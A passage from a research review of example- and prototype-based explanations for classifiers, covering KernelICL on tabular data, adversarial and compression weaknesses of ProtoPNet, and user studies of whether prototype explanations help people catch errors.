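Miftachov and colleagues use the perplexity of the weights, $\exp(-\sum_i w_i\log w_i)$, to measure how many examples have substantial weight. Five equal weights have a perplexity of 5, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a perplexity of about 2.6 because one example has most of the weight. The table gives averages over 55 two-class datasets, with perplexity as a percentage of the number of training examples.

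| Final layer | Accuracy (%) | Relative perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL's own head | 83.05 | – |
| Newly trained head with a hidden layer | 82.91 | – |
| Gaussian weights, $\gamma$ tuned | 82.87 | 28.63 |
| kNN, $k$ tuned | 82.79 | 11.89 |
| kNN, $k=5$ | 81.28 | 0.28 |

The tuned versions of the transparent final layer lose almost no accuracy, but they are hardly practical to inspect. With 1,000 training rows, a relative perplexity of 28.63 per cent is equivalent to about 286 equally weighted rows. Using five neighbours makes the explanation short enough to read, but lowers accuracy by about 1.8 points compared with TabICL's own head.

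Five neighbours can still be informative. On a dataset about diabetes among the Pima people, KernelICL with $k=5$ classified 75.3 per cent of 154 test patients correctly, against 68.8 per cent for kNN on the raw columns. KernelICL's neighbours were also closer to the patient than kNN's in glucose level and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature, but further away in skin thickness and insulin. A doctor would probably find such neighbours more relevant, although Miftachov and colleagues caution that the match with medical knowledge needs clinical validation.

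### Close in the representation, different to the eye

All these explanations by example assume that inputs with similar representations also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds. They took correctly classified pictures in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as one bird's head to another's. They tried to move the match elsewhere by altering a few patches by at most 8/255 of the pixel range, too little for a person to notice. In one case the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach. They moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5 per cent of 200 test pictures with a ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with a ResNet-34.

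The assumption can also fail without an attack on the network. In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training pictures of half the species. The compression was barely visible, but removing it from a test picture sharply lowered the similarity to the best-matching prototype. Accuracy with the ResNet-18 was 80.19 per cent when the test pictures had the same compression as the training pictures, and 44.75 per cent when no test pictures were compressed. The network had evidently learned to use the compression as a clue to the species, which a person shown two matching patches of feathers could not have known.

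Both problems have partial remedies. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0 per cent on the ResNet-18, but it also reduced accuracy on normal pictures from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent. Compressing randomly chosen training pictures from every species made the similarity scores much steadier and took far less computation. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on normal pictures was no worse with the ResNet-18, at 76.32 per cent, and about two points lower with the ResNet-34. This remedy only works for a clue that somebody has already thought of.

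Later work suggests that the weakness is not specific to ProtoPNet. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) showed that a newer prototype network could classify birds with 85 per cent accuracy using patches of car pictures as its prototypes. The same objection applies to class means, because the distance to a mean reflects whatever the network has encoded, whether or not a person can see it in the image.

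*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) proposes explaining a prediction with a set of facts about the representation that guarantees it, so that any input satisfying them gets the same class. The small example shows how this could work for class means. A's mean is 5.39 from B's and 5.10 from C's, so any input within 2.55 of A's mean, half the smaller distance, must be nearer to A's mean than to either of the others. The input is 2.24 away, so that distance alone guarantees the prediction. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the approach to other prototype-based designs. The guarantee rules out explanations that omit something decisive, but it doesn't make the prototypes look any more like the input.

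### Do the explanations help people?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants to compare four kinds of explanation for image classifiers. Two of the four, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, used prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Participants saw bird pictures without species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

When participants saw one prediction at a time, they accepted 73.2 per cent of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6 per cent of its incorrect ones. For ProtoTree the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 per cent. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They did better with GradCAM, which highlights important regions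 of the image and uses no prototypes, at 71.2 per cent. Participants' ratings of how similar the matched patches were barely correlated with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06).

Participants still valued the explanations enough that, on average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. That seems like a lot of accuracy to give up for explanations that did so little to help them catch errors.

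Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to parts of this design. They argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people interpret the scale differently. They also object that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores the networks use, and that the rectangles around matched patches could cover the bird when the network had responded to the background. In their own study, participants judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of the subject and whether it matched the marked region of the new image, and also guessed the network's decision from its ten strongest prototypes.

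| Method | Acceptable prototypes (%) | Acceptable matches (%) | Decisions guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

The better design confirmed the earlier result about similarity, since participants accepted fewer than half the matches for every method. They could still guess most decisions, but they could have done this by adding up the votes without studying the pictures. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, and the instructions told participants to look at the numbers. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only images for which the ten strongest prototypes gave the same decision as the full set, which was just 12 per cent of images for ProtoPool. The high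 scores show that people can follow a short tally. This is encouraging for the margin between class means, which is just as easy to follow.

Prototype explanations are still weakest at helping people detect errors. *EPIC* (2025), which adds such explanations to existing networks, reports that participants trusted correct predictions but had trouble recognising wrong ones. Participants did better than chance at telling which of the two leading classes the network had chosen.

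Some newer designs try to bring the prototypes closer to human judgement. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses people's feedback to correct the prototypes. Kim and Ha train one representation both to classify an image and to reconstruct it, so that the prototypes the network selects should share visible features with the input. Across five datasets, their network improved automatic measures of visual similarity by 17 per cent over an earlier method. They found a trade-off between the explanations and accuracy, and chose default settings that favour the explanations. However, they didn't test the explanations on people, and automatic measures can be poor substitutes for such tests. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, automatic measures of how well heatmaps covered the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions.

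None of these user studies tested plain class means. A useful experiment would show one group only the network's prediction, and show another group the prediction, the runner-up class, the margin between the two, and a few examples of each class near the boundary. If the second group caught more of the network's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers, the explanation would be worth providing.
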